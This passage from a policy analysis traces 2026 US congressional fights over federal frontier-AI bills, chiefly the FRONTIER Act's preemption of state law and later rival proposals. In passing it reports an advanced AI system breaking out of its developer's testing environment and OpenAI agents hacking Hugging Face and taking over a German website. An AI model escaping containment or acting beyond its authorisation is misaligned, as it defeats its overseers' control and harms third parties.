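Section 9 may be narrower than its sponsors intended. It would prevent a state from requiring developers to obtain an outside certificate before releasing a model, but it doesn't clearly prevent a state from banning the release of any model that the developer's own tests show can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Such a law would require no disclosure, outside audit or report. Section 121 would very probably have blocked it. A developer could still argue implied preemption because Congress had chosen emergency orders as the way to stop dangerous models, but section 9's express preemption would not settle the case.

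### Who changed the sponsors' minds

Lori Trahan's office said in *What They're Saying* that the sponsors had spent seven weeks reworking the draft in response to comments, partly to narrow its preemption of state law. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters thanked "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" and said that he had supported the first draft to get a better bill. Neither document mentions the letter of 18 June.

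Trahan had also been open to revising the draft before the letter existed. She was cautiously optimistic when she spoke to reporters on 9 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). Senior Democrats had by then rejected the draft as it stood, and state legislators objected to the preemption clause a week later. The letter added to that pressure, and some of its signers may have spoken to the sponsors privately. But the sponsors did not single out the letter in anything they said in July, and Section 9 still set a ceiling rather than the federal floor the signers wanted, though over a much smaller area.

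H.R. 9925 is closer to the exchange Bullock had called reasonable, in which federal frontier laws replace state ones. Bullock called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but said it still had flaws and would be hard to pass.

Other supporters in the collection from Lori Trahan's office were more measured, and several thought the sponsors had listened to them. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft but said important issues remained. Nat Purser of AVERI praised the narrower preemption and the stronger audits. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, liked that the bill would leave most of the industry alone.

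The collection includes no statements from unions, Demand Progress or Public Citizen. An office gathering praise for its own bill has no reason to print criticism, so their absence does not show whether they opposed it. It suggests, though, that the revision won over people who work on frontier safety sooner than the wider coalition that had organised against preemption. Lori Trahan's office later publicised one exception in an *ICYMI*, an analysis by the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge. In it, Nicholas Garcia called the bill "the best proposal (so far)" and argued that frontier AI needs binding rules.

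Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had organised the state legislators' letter, took a position between support and opposition in its response, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

Events may have mattered as much as lobbying. On the day the bill was introduced, Erin Houchin pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and she used the incident to argue for mandatory reporting. She did not mention state laws, though she had in June.

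### From July to the midterm elections

The House sent H.R. 9925 to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill did not get a quick vote. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

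Worrying news about AI continued during these months. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and others that had taken over a German website and turned it into a message board. The Senate was in recess until 14 September. Two days after it returned, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, publicly urged House leaders to act (Office of Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

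*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Florida, a Republican-led state, asked for an order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The June draft would have barred states from restricting model development. Section 121 might not have stopped Florida if its claims rested on general law, but OpenAI would certainly have raised it.

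House Republicans' position shifted somewhat. In early October Brett Guthrie, the chair of Energy and Commerce, said he supported a "kill switch" for AI models that "go rogue", as Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. Section 8 of H.R. 9925, which was before Guthrie's committee, would have given the commerce secretary a similar power.

By then, many Democrats worried more that a federal bill would pass than that none would. Hashim and Irwin report a fear that Republicans would push through a bill of their choice in the "lame-duck" session, between the November elections and the start of the new Congress. They named H.R. 9925 as one candidate. Another was a bill that John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was reportedly preparing with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, though the two seemed far from a deal.

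### Three proposals that leave stronger state laws alone

On 19 November Trahan's office published a summary of another update to the FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. By 4 December the bill was one of three serious proposals on frontier AI in Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws, and call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

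As introduced, Section 9 of Trahan's bill would have stopped states from adding to the federal rules on disclosure, audits and incidents. The revised version would let states keep stricter rules, making the federal rules a minimum, as the June signers had asked.

Trahan may have lost a partner over the revision. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revised bill, although Trahan has said that they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues do not explain his absence. He had said the July bill would give developers clear rules, and his office's announcement promised a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state laws. A federal floor cannot prevent one. The other two Republicans who had sponsored H.R. 9925 were not backing the revision either.

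The other two proposals appeared in the first week of December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act with Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. The bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet federal safety standards, and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. It was the only one of the three proposals with backers from both parties.

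All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. All three would also leave stronger state laws in place, so the practical difference for the states is how far each would let them go beyond the federal minimum.

The revised FRONTIER Act would leave states the most room to set their own safety standards, because it contains no binding federal ones for them to exceed. Under the SAFE AI Act, a state would first have to compare its standards with the federal ones, and it is not always easy to judge which are "stronger". For example, a state law might cover more companies but give them longer to report an accident. Companies and attorneys general would probably argue over such cases, but the stakes would be lower than under section 121, where a state that lost had no rule at all.

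Under the MONITOR Act, if the Commerce Department approved a model and California then banned it, the developer might argue that the ban frustrated the federal decision, much as Honda argued about airbags. A clear statement that states may go further would weaken that argument considerably, but whether it would defeat the argument depends on the exact wording.

A floor also makes slow federal rules less dangerous. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. Under a federal ceiling that took effect immediately, developers in California could have had no state or federal duties during that time. With a floor, California would continue to enforce SB 53, though people in most other states would have to wait for the federal rules.

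### Other routes to preemption

Preemption is still possible. Democrats wrote most of the three proposals, and only one Republican has put her name to any of them, so they are better evidence of what Democrats will now accept than of what could pass. Republicans still control both chambers until January. Congress usually finishes the annual defence bill in the weeks before then, and supporters of preemption tried to use that bill in 2025.

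The White House has concentrated on voluntary measures. Lau and colleagues report that on 29 September executives of the leading AI companies signed a frontier safety accord with Trump, who had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" earlier that month. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, then gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Obernolte and Trahan had proposed requiring similar audits by law, but a voluntary agreement cannot override a state statute, so companies that signed the accord still have to comply with SB 53.

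The accord may still weaken the case for trading preemption for federal audits. In June, the sponsors were offering audits that no law then required. If companies hire auditors by the end of December anyway, supporters of state laws have less to gain from accepting preemption. These audits would be worth less than statutory ones, because a company could withdraw without paying a fine.

Democrats won control of Congress in November and will take over in January. They will then decide which AI bills come to a vote, but to enact one they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Trump has wanted a single federal standard since at least November 2025. H.R. 9925, with its ceiling on state frontier rules, will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.
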